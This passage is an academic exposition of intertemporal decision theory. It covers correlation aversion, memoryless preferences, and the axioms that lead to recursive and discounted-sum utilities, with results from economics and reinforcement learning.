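When u = φ(V), a concave φ produces this aversion. In the example with γ = 0.9, both gambles have an average total of 0.95, but the all-or-nothing gamble yields either 0 or 1.9, while the mixed gamble yields 0.9 or 1. A concave φ gives the wider spread a lower expected utility. The farmer makes the same choice for a different reason, because a second dry day is useless to him even without risk. A failed test can therefore result from either φ or the ranking of sure trajectories, and one needs the riskless tests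 to tell which.

In *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, Rohde and Yu (2022) distinguish between evaluating risk first and evaluating time first. If someone replaces each day's lottery with the sure amount she finds equally good, and then adds up over time, correlation between days can't affect her valuation, because each day's lottery is the same in both gambles. It can affect her valuation if she first values each possible trajectory and then weighs the risk. When the VNM utility is a discounted sum, both orders give the same result.

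Whether utility is additive matters more when one random draw affects many days. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) illustrates this with a job for life in which the daily wage determines daily consumption. It compares a wage drawn afresh each day with one that has the same odds on any given day but different odds over the whole life. Over a thousand days, with no discounting and with φ as the square root, a single coin toss that makes every day good or every day bad is as good as 250 good days for certain. A separate toss each morning is as good as almost 500. Without a curved φ, the two gambles are equally good, each worth 500 good days. Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, calls this indifference a strong assumption, since a consumer may well find lasting shocks worse than temporary ones.

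Correlation aversion also loosens the link that a discounted sum imposes between dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. Economists measure willingness to accept unevenness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is high for someone who readily shifts consumption to dates when it is cheaper. If utility is additive and v is the usual power function, the coefficient of relative risk aversion is exactly one divided by this elasticity, so an economist who sees people shift little consumption between dates has to conclude that they are extremely averse to risk. Bommier shows in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion* that any difference between the coefficient and the inverse of the elasticity is related in a simple way to the degree of correlation aversion.

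A weaker condition than additive independence leaves room for correlation aversion of a simple kind. Risk independence holds when lotteries over some periods rank the same way whatever is fixed in the other periods. If it holds in both directions for two days, and f and g are zero at the reference outcomes, then

u(x, y) = f(x) + g(y) + k f(x)g(y)

for some constant k. The reason is that VNM utility is unique up to scale and an added constant. Changing today's outcome can only shift and rescale the utility of tomorrow's, so u(x, y) = f(x) + b(x)g(y) for some b(x). By the same reasoning with the days exchanged, u(x, y) = g(y) + c(y)f(x). The two expressions agree for every x and y only if b(x) = 1 + k f(x), with the same k throughout.

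With k = 0 this is a plain sum, a negative k gives correlation aversion, and a positive k gives a preference for correlation. The saturating total has k = −1, so its two good days give 0.393 + 0.393 − 0.393² = 0.632. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, derive the additive and multiplicative forms, and a further one called quasi-additive, from conditions of this type. The result also simplifies testing, because if risk independence holds, one comparison between an all-or-nothing gamble and a mixed one is enough to show whether k is zero. Without risk independence, a person may be indifferent between the two gambles for one pair of outcomes but not for another.

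### What people choose

The experiments mostly find correlation aversion on average, with a good deal of variation between people. All of them use money.

*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 413 adult Danes, recruited in the autumn of 2009. Each subject made 40 choices between a mixed and an all-or-nothing pair of payments, with two weeks to a year between the dates. In one version, the mixed option gave a 10 per cent chance of 3,850 kroner at the earlier date and 100 at the later, and a 90 per cent chance of the reverse. The all-or-nothing option gave a 10 per cent chance of 3,850 kroner at both dates and a 90 per cent chance of 100 at both. The 10 per cent chance in each option then rose in steps of ten points, until the last choice was between the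 certainty of 3,850 kroner followed by 100 and the certainty of 3,850 at both dates.

These answers depend on v and γ as well as φ, so the subjects also chose among lotteries payable the same day and among sure payments at different dates. Andersen and colleagues estimated v, γ and φ jointly, with φ(V) = V^(1−η)/(1−η). This function is a straight line when η = 0 and corresponds to the square root when η = 0.5. They estimated η at 0.32, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40. At these estimates, people would give up 1,522 kroner in expected payments to avoid the risk in an even gamble between two payments of 3,850 kroner and two of 100. With η set to zero and v unchanged, this risk premium would be 910 kroner.

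A side result matters more to anyone who wants a discount factor from such data, because it shows that a mistake about φ can distort the estimate of impatience. The estimated discount rate was 11.4 per cent a year, but it fell to 7.7 per cent when φ was forced to be a straight line, and to 1.3 per cent when φ was allowed a more flexible shape. The corresponding yearly discount factors are about 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99.

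To measure correlation aversion without assuming particular formulas, Rohde and Yu asked 256 students in Rotterdam how much money today would be as good as receiving 5 or 10 euros, with even odds, at each of two dates. The two payments could be equal, opposite (5 euros at one date and 10 at the other) or independent. In all three time frames, the students valued opposite payments more than equal ones, by an average of 6 to 8 per cent of the value of independent payments. However, Rohde and Yu classified 34 to 38 per cent of the students as neutral and 12 to 17 per cent as liking correlation. Neither the wording nor the time at which students learned the result changed the degree of aversion.

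The independent payments also allow a test of VNM itself. With two independent coin tosses, GG, GB, BG and BB each have a probability of one quarter. This is the same as an even chance of playing the gamble with equal payments (GG or BB) or the one with opposite payments (GB or BG). Under VNM, the expected utility of independent payments must therefore be midway between those of the other two gambles, so someone who prefers independent payments to equal ones must also prefer opposite payments to independent ones. Between 58 and 68 per cent of subjects, depending on the time frame, broke this rule. Rohde and Yu conclude that most subjects violated expected utility even in a form that doesn't assume additivity.

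I would not put too much weight on that majority.

Subjects answered in steps of one euro, about the size of the average effect, so rounding alone can make a person look neutral in one comparison and averse in the other. An error in valuing the independent payments also pushes the two measures in opposite directions, because that value is added in one and subtracted in the other. Such errors would produce a negative relation between the measures like the one Rohde and Yu found.

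Lanier and colleagues gave 103 undergraduates in Singapore 41 budgets of 100 tokens each to spend on four assets. Each asset paid out on one side of a coin, either one week or nine weeks later. The researchers then measured how closely each subject's purchases fitted any utility function with a given property. Almost 80 per cent behaved as if they maximised a utility function in which earlier payment is better and the side of the coin doesn't matter, without ever wasting more than 5 per cent of a budget. Only 22.3 per cent met that standard when the function also had to be correlation neutral, compared with more than 75 per cent when it had to be correlation averse instead. Aversion is easier to fit than neutrality, because its weak form includes neutrality as a limiting case, but the drop from almost 80 per cent to 22.3 per cent is too large to dismiss.

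These experiments share the problem that people need not spend money on the day they receive it. Suppose a subject pools her two prizes and spends them evenly. Equal payments then give her a total of 10 or 20 euros, while opposite payments always give her 15. If she is at all risk averse, she prefers the opposite payments, even if her utility from consumption is exactly a discounted sum. Rohde and Yu reply that pooling is less plausible when the payments are 23 weeks apart, and that they found similar results with that delay. That helps, but an experiment with outcomes that people cannot store, such as comfort or pain, would be a better test of additivity.

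### Whether reason requires indifference to correlation

Even if most people are correlation averse, they might be making a mistake. The best argument that they are is that today has the same prospects under both gambles, and so does tomorrow. If a life is good only because of how good its days are, it is hard to see what could make the mixed gamble better.

The reply is that she is choosing between whole lives, not separate days. The all-or-nothing gamble gives her an even chance of a life with no good days, while the mixed gamble guarantees at least one. The odds for each day, taken separately, don't show this difference. Similarly, many people would accept chronic pain in half the decades of their lives for certain to avoid an even chance of chronic pain in all of them. They can explain their reason clearly, and their preference violates no VNM axiom.

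A defender of additivity can object that a second decade of pain is usually worse than the first, because the person is worn down and has lost hope. On this view, v should include that extra harm, and counting the correlation as well would count the same harm twice. The aversion to correlation may well weaken for someone who really imagines a second decade no worse than the first. But this objection doesn't defend additivity in general. Treating "pain after pain" as an outcome for the second decade raises the same problem as "curry after pasta", since that outcome cannot follow a good decade. And if v may include every concern about how periods fit together, additivity no longer rules anything out.

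Another argument for additivity is that if V measures how good a life is, anyone who is cautious about V gives up expected good without gaining anything in return. This argument depends on how the units of V are defined. In the riskless derivation, two improvements are equal in size when each would exactly make up for the same sacrifice on another day. It does not follow that the two improvements should count equally in a gamble. Traeger, who considers how an agency should decide rather than how people behave, finds no convincing normative argument for denying a decision maker the more general attitude to risk.

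Some people care about the shape of a life for reasons that have little to do with risk. One person may think a good second half is worth more after a bad first half because it redeems the struggle, so she will prefer the mixed gamble. Another may have a life's work that comes to nothing unless both halves go well, so he will prefer the all-or-nothing gamble. Both reject additivity even when outcomes are certain. They disagree with defenders of additivity about what makes a life good, and an appeal to consistency alone cannot settle that disagreement.

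Correlation can also matter for practical reasons. In *Time discounting under uncertainty*, Bastianello and Faro (2020) give the example of a firm choosing between solar and carbon technology before an election that either party is equally likely to win. Solar earns a subsidy of 10 if the Democrats win, and carbon earns 10 if the Republicans win, so the firm is indifferent. Then the government postpones the subsidies by a year, and the Republicans promise every firm a tax cut worth 7 in the meantime if they win. The firm now gets either 10 or 7 with solar, but either 17 in total or nothing with carbon. Discounted expected utility requires it to remain indifferent, because the tax cut is the same for both technologies, but a prudent manager would choose solar. If the firm can borrow and insure freely, it has much less reason to care about the correlation, and may choose well by comparing discounted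 sums of money.

For small gambles, the issue hardly matters even to someone with a strongly curved φ. Suppose φ is the square root and her life will contain only the two days in the gambles. Choosing the mixed gamble over the all-or-nothing one is then worth 0.47 of a good day to her. If she is already sure of a total of 1,000 good days, the same choice is worth about 0.0002 of a good day, because φ is almost straight over so short a stretch. An additive utility is therefore a reasonable approximation for many everyday choices, whether or not it is one for whole lives. The approximation is least reliable for risks that persist. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Stanca, 2023) argues that aversion to such risks drives many results about asset prices, climate policy and taxation in models with recursive utilities, such as Epstein–Zin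 utility.

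## Checking that the past does not affect how futures are ranked

A person who is averse to correlation has no additive utility, but she may still be able to choose her next step without consulting her past. To find out when she can, we set additivity aside, return to the four VNM axioms for lotteries over trajectories, and add memorylessness. If τ is a beginning, and L and M are lotteries over what comes next, this condition requires that

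τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M,

where τ·L means that τ happens for certain and L then determines the rest.

### Two ideas in one condition

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, splits memorylessness into two assumptions. One is that the future is risk independent of the past (his Assumption 3). If a person prefers one lottery over futures to another when today's outcome is good, she also prefers it when today's outcome is bad. The other is stationarity for at least one filler (his Assumption 2). She could put some outcome in front of any two lotteries, postponing both by a period, without changing their ranking. Together these amount to memorylessness, because if one filler leaves the ranking unchanged and today's outcome never affects it, then every filler leaves it unchanged.

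We can test both ideas with the break-even probability of GB, which is the probability of GG at which a gamble between GG and BB is exactly as good as GB. We find it first for today and tomorrow, then for the two days after a good day, and then for the two days after a bad day. In each case, all later days are bad. Memorylessness requires all three probabilities to be equal.

| Utility | Starting today | After a good day | After a bad day |
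|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Saturating total | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Variable factor | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 71% | 40% | 40% |
| Square root of the discounted sum | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| At least one good day | 100% | any chance | 100% |

Suppose someone gives three days the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, perhaps because the third is her birthday. She ranks futures the same way after a good day as after a bad one, but postponing them still affects her choice, whatever fills the delay. Her utility is additive, so additivity does not imply memorylessness. Nor does memorylessness imply additivity, since the saturating total is memoryless but not additive.

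An agent whose utility is the square root of the discounted sum satisfies stationarity when the filler is a bad day. Putting a bad day in front multiplies the discounted sum of what follows by 0.9, and so its square root by √0.9, which changes no ranking. After a good day, her total is at least 1, where the square root is less curved, so she accepts the gamble at a lower chance of GG. She ranks sure trajectories exactly as the discounted sum does, so she violates stationarity only in choices that involve risk.

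### A reward and a multiplier for each step

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove what memorylessness adds to the VNM axioms. A step t in their setting records the state the agent left, the action it took and the state it reached. The finite trajectories include the empty trajectory ε, in which nothing happens. The lotteries that memorylessness compares must start from the state in which the beginning ends. A preference satisfies the VNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) for each step such that the function defined by u(ε) = 0 and

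u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

is a VNM utility for it.

The proof uses the fact that VNM utility is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Let u be a VNM utility with u(ε) = 0, where ε is the empty trajectory, and let t be any step. We can score a lottery L over what follows t by its expected utility, u(L), or by the expected utility of the same lottery with t in front, u(t·L). Both scores are expectations over L, because putting t in front changes the trajectories but not their probabilities. By memorylessness, both rank lotteries in the same order. They are therefore VNM utilities for the same ranking, so u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L) with m(t) > 0. Setting L = ε shows that r(t) is the utility of the step by itself.

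Conversely, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two expectations is larger. Putting a longer beginning in front of both futures only repeats this operation, so every utility of this form is memoryless.

The preference determines r up to a common positive scale. It determines m(t) exactly, unless everything that can follow t is as good as stopping there, in which case any multiplier works. The chooser therefore needs only two numbers for each kind of step, whereas the VNM axioms alone would require one for each trajectory.

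An experimenter could measure a multiplier with a pair of gambles. Suppose the subject prefers continuation A to continuation B. The first gamble gives t followed by A with probability q, and B without t otherwise. The second gives t followed by B with probability q, and A without t otherwise. She is indifferent when

q[u(t·A) − u(t·B)] = (1 − q)[u(A) − u(B)],

so m(t) = (1 − q)/q. A multiplier of 0.6 corresponds to q = 0.625. If q changes with the choice of A and B, memorylessness fails. Bowling and colleagues build their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, from this comparison. The questions are somewhat artificial, because they ask the subject to compare trajectories of different lengths, and it is not obvious what that means if a trajectory is a whole life.

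### How the multiplier can vary

The recursion is weaker than a discounted sum because m may depend on what happens in the step. For the saturating total, let x be 1 for a good day and 0 for a bad one, and let n be the number of good days that follow. Then

1 − exp(−0.5(x + n)) = [1 − exp(−0.5x)] + exp(−0.5x)[1 − exp(−0.5n)],

so r = 1 − exp(−0.5x) and m = exp(−0.5x). A good day has a reward of 0.393 and a multiplier of 0.607, while a bad day has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The multiplier of 0.607 has nothing to do with delay. A good day makes later good days less valuable because it partly satisfies her. A bad day takes just as long and leaves their value unchanged.

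The variable-factor utility already has the required form, with multipliers of 0.9 and 0.6.

"At least one good day" violates memorylessness, which does not allow a strict preference to turn into indifference. The farmer prefers a dry day to a wet one, but after a dry day he is indifferent between them. We can still write his utility as a recursion by giving a dry day a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 0, and a wet day a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's theorem excludes a zero multiplier, but Bowling and colleagues allow any multiplier from 0 to 1, so his preferences satisfy their axiom. In reinforcement learning, a zero multiplier can also mark the end of an episode, such as a game, after which nothing affects the result.

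### Infinite trajectories

Epstein's Theorem 1 gives the recursion for lotteries over infinite trajectories of consumption, where consumption in each period lies between zero and some upper limit. Suppose the person is not indifferent between all trajectories, has a continuous VNM utility, and satisfies both of his assumptions. Her utility is then

U = r(x0) + m(x0)r(x1) + m(x0)m(x1)r(x2) + ...,

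where r and m are continuous and m is always strictly between 0 and 1. The bound on m comes from the infinite horizon and the continuity of U, since Epstein does not assume impatience.

His proof uses the uniqueness of VNM utility twice. It shows that changing the first outcome can only shift and rescale the utility of what follows, and that the same is true of delaying the future by placing a particular filler before it. Combining these results gives the recursion, and applying it repeatedly gives the infinite sum.

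The saturating total does not meet these conditions. Since a bad day has a multiplier of 1, a single good day after a million years of bad ones is worth as much as a single good day now, which violates continuity. The saturating total also gives the highest possible utility to every trajectory with infinitely many good days, however rare. It is better suited to a limited number of periods.

On infinite trajectories, the rewards are less informative than they look. Epstein shows that the preference determines m, but that we can replace r with br + a(1 − m) for any constant a and any positive b. Suppose every day has a reward of −1, but a good day has a multiplier of 0.5 and a bad day a multiplier of 0.8. Good days for ever are worth −1/(1 − 0.5) = −2, and bad days for ever are worth −1/(1 − 0.8) = −5. A good day is better although its reward is the same, because it shrinks the negative utility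 of the future by more. With a = 10/3 and b = 2/3, we get rewards of 1 for a good day and 0 for a bad one, with the same multipliers and the same preferences. (For finite trajectories, setting the utility of the empty trajectory to zero removes this freedom.)

The same rescaling works for any infinite-horizon utility of this form over good and bad days, provided that both multipliers are below one and good days forever are better than bad days forever. In this setting, every memoryless preference takes the same form as the variable-factor utility, with two multipliers to choose where a discounted sum has only one.

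### States and policies instead of trajectories

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derives the recursion from preferences over prospects instead of trajectories. A prospect (s, Π) is a state s paired with a policy Π, which specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might meet.

He avoids bare trajectories because they leave out what might have happened. Suppose a driver takes a mountain road that may be icy and finds it clear. Her trajectory is the same whether she would have turned back at the first sign of ice or driven on. Anyone who ranks such trajectories has to decide whether to judge only the result or also the risk she took, and judging the risk requires guessing what she would have done. Bare policies do not work either, because which policy is better can depend on the state.

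This objection is weaker against lotteries over trajectories, because they include the trajectories with ice and their probabilities. It is more serious for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from people's comparisons, often of individual trajectories. Pitis acknowledges a separate difficulty with prospects. An agent can choose only between policies from its current state, so its behaviour cannot reveal a preference between prospects that start in different states. To give such preferences meaning, he imagines a choice from behind a veil of ignorance, much like that of a designer who is unsure which history the agent's internal state will represent.

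Pitis uses seven axioms:

- Asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity are the VNM axioms, stated for strict preference.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions makes the agent indifferent between two policies that produce the same stochastic process from its present state.
- Dynamic consistency says that the agent prefers action a followed by Π to action a followed by Ω exactly when it prefers Π to Ω from the lottery over states to which a leads.
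- Horizon continuity says that following Π for n steps and then switching to another policy approaches the utility of following Π throughout as n grows.

He also assumes Markov preference, which means that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the date or on the history before the starting state. Dynamic consistency preserves the ranking from one step to the next, so together these two conditions have much the same effect as Epstein's two assumptions.

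Theorem 3 says that there are a reward R and a positive multiplier Γ such that

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected value of U(s′, Π),

where aΠ means taking action a and then following Π, and s′ is the state that the agent reaches. The proof again compares two VNM utilities for the same ranking, and does not need horizon continuity. Γ depends on the state and the action but not on where the action leads. If a day's quality is a matter of chance and affects the value of later days, one has to describe a good day and a bad day as different states, so that each can have its own multiplier. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh regard their version as simpler, because they add one axiom to VNM where Pitis adds two axioms and an assumption, and because there are far fewer finite trajectories than pairs of states and policies.

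Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, restates the theorem for deterministic policies, so that all chance comes from the environment or from a lottery that nature draws before the agent begins. This restriction allows for an agent that values having a choice and so may prefer choosing between two actions to a lottery that imposes them with the same probabilities. That preference would violate VNM independence if the agent's own random choices counted as lotteries. The restated theorem does not count them as lotteries, and the original proof still applies. Pitis must separately assume that the recursion still holds when the agent will face such choices later.

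### Planning from the present state

Memorylessness makes planning much easier. If an agent has reached its present state by way of τ and continues with τ′, the utility of the whole is

u(τ) + m(τ)u(τ′),

where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers along τ. The past adds a constant and multiplies the rest by a positive number, so the continuation with the highest expected utility by itself is also the best one after τ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, provided that every policy has a well-defined value and the world is Markovian, which means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. A card player whose preferences are memoryless may still have to remember which cards have been played if her description of the state omits them.

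The agent can find such a policy by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision. Suppose a person with the variable-factor utility has five days left, and each day she can rest or go on an outing. Resting gives a middling day, with a reward of 0.3 and a multiplier of 0.75. An outing gives a good day with probability one third and a bad day otherwise, whatever happened before, so its expected reward is 0.333 and its expected multiplier is 0.7.

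| Days left | Value if she rests today | Value if she goes out today | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.333 | Go out |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.567 | Go out |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.730 | Go out |
| 4 | 0.848 | 0.844 | Rest |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.927 | Rest |

The values in each row are the best value from the row above, multiplied by 0.75 for rest or 0.7 for an outing, plus that day's expected reward. She should rest for two days and then go out for three, however the earlier outings turn out. When many days remain, the higher multiplier for resting matters more than the slightly higher reward for going out.

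The plan took five comparisons. Without memorylessness, the best choice on the last day could depend on which of 81 sequences of good, middling and bad days came before, and the plan could take 121. More generally, when preferences depend on the past, the relevant state can be the entire history, even if the world is Markovian (Haskell, 2026, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*).

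In Epstein's model of economic growth, a planner who revises her decisions later needs to know how much capital she has, but not how much she consumed while accumulating it. Epstein notes that this behaviour is equivalent to the future being risk independent of the past.

The farmer violates memorylessness, but he can also plan from the present state. After a dry day he is indifferent between all continuations, so whatever was best before is still among the best. Memory is necessary only when the past can reverse a preference.

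### When the past matters

The appeal of memorylessness is clear in the case of a person who sits through a dull film only because she has paid for the ticket. Most economists would tell her to ignore the money, since it is gone whether she stays or leaves. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate the assumption more generally. In a Markovian world, the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing possible futures.

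But information can matter to a choice without helping anyone predict its consequences. Suppose a man promised his brother that he would never sell the family boat. The brother has since died, nobody else knows of the promise, and it has no effect on the boat's condition or price. Because of the promise, the man prefers to keep a boat he would otherwise sell. His preference is coherent and violates none of the VNM axioms, even if he is mistaken about what he owes the dead.

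Promises to the living are less clear-cut. If someone has promised to help a friend move on Saturday, the friend is now counting on her, and that is a fact about the present. If she keeps promises only to avoid disappointing people, she can therefore have memoryless preferences as long as the state includes what others expect of her. If she thinks the promise itself binds her, the state must also include the promise for her preferences to be memoryless.

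The same question arises about variety. Someone who wants curry because she had pasta last night may be tired of pasta. Her present appetite then explains the preference and can be part of the state. But someone who wants a varied week of meals for its own sake needs to know what she has already eaten to choose the next one.

The recursion cannot hold for a parent who wants two children to take turns fairly. Each day the parent lets either Ann or Ben sit in the front of the car. If Ann sat there yesterday, the parent prefers to give Ben the seat today, and if Ben did, the parent prefers to give it to Ann. With a positive multiplier, the first preference implies that u(Ben) is greater than u(Ann), and the second implies the opposite. A coin toss each morning would give each child the same chance every day, but it could also give Ann the seat all week, which the parent would consider unfair.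 Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, observe that fairness in a sequence of decisions often depends on its history, and that one often needs to assess it along the way as well as at the end. Here the state only needs to record who sat in front last, but a parent who wants to even out the turns over a whole year needs a running count.

Pitis defends Markov preference partly on practical grounds, because typical reinforcement learning agents choose based only on their current state. That is a good reason to look for memoryless goals when designing such an agent, but it doesn't give the people whose goals the agent is supposed to serve any reason to stop caring about keeping promises or taking turns.

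The past can also affect how much risk a person is willing to take. Haskell mentions research on people whose attitude to risk depends on earlier disappointments and pleasant surprises. Someone who maximizes the expected square root of the discounted sum may, after many good years, accept a gamble with her remaining ones that she would have refused when she was young, because she is sure of a good life either way. Memorylessness rules this out. If she cares about the undiscounted total of good in her life, and that total can vary continuously, the only concave forms of φ that memorylessness permits are a straight line and an exponential curve like that of the saturating total. With either form, she must be equally cautious about the next ten years however good or bad her life has been so far.

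## Checking that one discount factor fits every step

Memoryless preferences give each step a reward r and a multiplier m. To get a discounted sum, the multiplier has to be the same number for every step. Someone who has already confirmed that her utility is additive under risk doesn't need a further test. If her preferences are memoryless, the all-or-nothing gamble (GG or BB) exceeds the mixed gamble (GB or BG) in expected utility by

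½[m(G) − m(B)][u(G) − u(B)],

so if she is indifferent between the gambles, good and bad days have the same multiplier. For the variable factor, the formula gives ½ × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15, which is the gap between the 0.95 and 0.8 found earlier.

The formula also links correlation aversion to discounting. If a person with memoryless preferences is averse to correlation, her multiplier is lower for good days than for bad ones, so she gives the future less weight after a good day.

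Other ways to establish a single discount factor use conditions that don't involve correlation, but some of the theorems people cite for them prove a weaker result.

### Ranking the first two periods independently of the future

Epstein's Theorem 2 starts from the conditions that gave the recursion for infinite trajectories, with every multiplier strictly between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the VNM utility is a discounted sum if and only if his Assumption 5 holds. Assumption 5, the counterpart for lotteries of Koopmans's condition 3′a, is that the ranking of lotteries over the first two periods does not depend on the trajectory that follows.

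Epstein proves this with Gorman's theorem on overlapping sets of periods. If we start from the recursion, some algebra is enough.

Consider the first day alone, and let F be the utility of everything after it. The whole trajectory is worth r(x0) + m(x0)F. Suppose lotteries over the first day rank in the same order whatever F is. Then r + mF1 and r + mF2 are VNM utilities for the same ranking, so each is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. This requires a straight-line relation between rewards and multipliers,

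m = a + br,

for some constants a and b. (If every outcome has the same reward, we first have to use the rescaling of rewards described earlier.) The trajectory is then worth aF + (1 + bF)r(x0). As long as 1 + bF is positive, the expected reward alone ranks lotteries over the first day.

One-period independence therefore still allows the multiplier to vary. With only good and bad days, it does not restrict the multipliers, because a straight line can always pass through two points. For the variable factor, the line is m = 0.6 + 0.3r. The middling day used earlier has a reward of 0.3 and a multiplier of 0.75, but the line gives 0.69 for that reward. If all later days are bad, a sure middling day today is as good as a 30 per cent chance of a good day and a 70 per cent chance of a bad one. If all later days are good, the chance of a good day has to be 45 per cent. With a multiplier of 0.69 for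 the middling day, it would be 30 per cent in both cases.

Now let F be the utility of everything after the first two days, and write r0, m0, r1 and m1 for their rewards and multipliers. The trajectory is worth r0 + m0r1 + m0m1F. Substituting the straight-line relation gives

(1 + abF)r0 + (1 + bF)m0r1 + a²F.

The last term is the same for all outcomes of the first two days, so it cannot affect their ranking. The other two terms give the same ranking for every F only if their weights, 1 + abF and 1 + bF, stay in the same proportion. For two values F1 and F2 this means that

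(1 + abF1)(1 + bF2) = (1 + abF2)(1 + bF1),

which simplifies to

b(a − 1)(F1 − F2) = 0.

Since F1 and F2 can differ, either b = 0 or a = 1. If b = 0, the multiplier is a for every outcome, and we have a discounted sum.

If a = 1, then m = 1 + br, and repeating the same day forever is worth r/(1 − m) = −1/b, whatever kind of day it is. Every other infinite trajectory is also worth −1/b, because putting a day in front of a trajectory multiplies the difference between its utility and −1/b by m, and over infinitely many days the difference shrinks to zero. The person would be indifferent between all trajectories, which Epstein's assumptions exclude.

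This last step requires an infinite horizon. The saturating total has m = 1 − r, so a = 1 and b = −1. Over a finite number of days, it ranks lotteries over the first two days independently of the rest, even though it is not a discounted sum. As we saw, it does not meet Epstein's conditions for infinite trajectories. Epstein points out that an earlier theorem by the economist Robert Pollak left open whether utility was additive or multiplicative, and that the infinite horizon removes this ambiguity. Anyone who relies on two-period independence over a fixed number of periods should therefore also compare the mixed and all-or-nothing gambles.

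We can test Assumption 5 by finding the break-even probability of GB, with GG as the better result and BB as the worse, and changing only what happens after the second day. The discounted sum with γ = 0.9 gives 53 per cent whatever follows. The variable factor gives 53 per cent if all later days are bad and 44 per cent if they are all good. Later days keep more of their value after GG than after GB, so the chance of GG is more attractive when those days are good.

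Epstein observes that Assumption 5 severely restricts the preferences allowed, though it may look like a mild addition. Among other things, it fixes the rate of time preference, which in his model is 1/m − 1 for someone who has the same outcome every period. Under the variable factor, this rate is 11 per cent for a life of good days and 67 per cent for a life of bad ones. He considers a variable rate an appealing generalisation. In his own growth model he lets the rate rise with consumption, which implies correlation aversion. He does this mainly because such models generally have several steady states, some of them unstable, when the rate falls with consumption. This technical reason is not evidence that people's rates rise with consumption.

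### Delaying one of two continuations

The axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference uses the gambles that measured a multiplier in the previous section. It requires the chooser to be indifferent between them when their two probabilities are 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)), which means that putting step t in front of two continuations A and B shrinks the difference in utility between them to a fraction γ(t) of its former size. For γ(t) = 0.9, the probabilities are 1/1.9, or about 52.6 per cent, and 0.9/1.9, or about 47.4 per cent. The axiom then requires indifference between these two lotteries:

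- A waits: t followed by A with a probability of 52.6 per cent, and B without t otherwise.
- B waits: t followed by B with a probability of 52.6 per cent, and A without t otherwise.

Suppose A and t are good days and B is a bad day. Under the discounted sum with γ = 0.9, the lottery in which A is delayed is worth (1/1.9) × 1.9 = 1. The lottery in which B is delayed is worth (1/1.9) × 1 + (0.9/1.9) × 1 = 1.

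Step t is equally likely in both lotteries, so the choice depends only on which continuation has to wait for it. At even odds, someone who discounts would rather delay the bad day. At odds of 52.6 to 47.4, she is more likely to get the good day in the lottery that delays it, which exactly makes up for the delay. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with γ = 1, where the odds are even and the chooser must not care which continuation waits, however much she prefers one to the other.

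Their Markov Reward Theorem applies to lotteries over finite trajectories. Given a function γ(t) with values from 0 to 1, a preference satisfies the four VNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some VNM utility follows the previous section's recursion with γ(t) as the multiplier.

To get from the axiom to the recursion, let A be τ and let B be the empty trajectory ε. Since ε has utility 0, the required indifference becomes u(t·τ) = u(t) + γ(t)u(τ), and we can define r(t) as u(t).

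This theorem gives a recursion in which each t can have its own factor γ(t), so it supports exponential discounting only if γ(t) is the same for all t. Bowling and colleagues let γ(t) vary on purpose, so that one theorem covers undiscounted totals, discounted sums and tasks that end. They also prove that if γ(t) can be any non-negative number, the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness (though, as we saw with the farmer, a multiplier of zero needs separate treatment).

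Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the axiom with a single γ for all steps and identify this version as the source of ordinary discounting. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) makes the same change under the name "fixed discount indifference". Its axiom requires only that a suitable factor exists, above 0 and at most 1. This wording is better for justifying a discounted sum because it lets the chooser's preferences determine the factor.

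For each kind of step, an experimenter would find the probability that makes a subject indifferent, then check that the probabilities agree. Under the variable factor, they would be 52.6 per cent for a good day and 62.5 per cent for a bad one.

A single discount factor is a stronger requirement if the chooser gives some aims absolute priority over others. Shakerinava and colleagues study this case by dropping the continuity axiom. Utility is then a list of numbers, and the chooser ranks two options by the first number on which they differ. Suppose a delivery robot's first aim is to avoid accidents and its second is to make deliveries. It could treat an accident next year as just as bad as one today, while discounting deliveries by a factor of 0.9 per step. Its preferences would be memoryless, but they would violate temporal γ-indifference, which applies the same γ to every number on the list.

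### Exchanging one beginning for another

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh have an axiom called additivity, which might seem to be the one a discounted sum needs. In fact it yields a sum with no discounting. Let τ1 and τ2 be beginnings that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries over what can follow, and let N and K be any other lotteries. The axiom requires that

p(τ1·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ1·M) + (1 − p)K

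exactly when the same holds with τ2 in place of τ1. Memorylessness is the special case in which τ2 is empty and N and K are the same.

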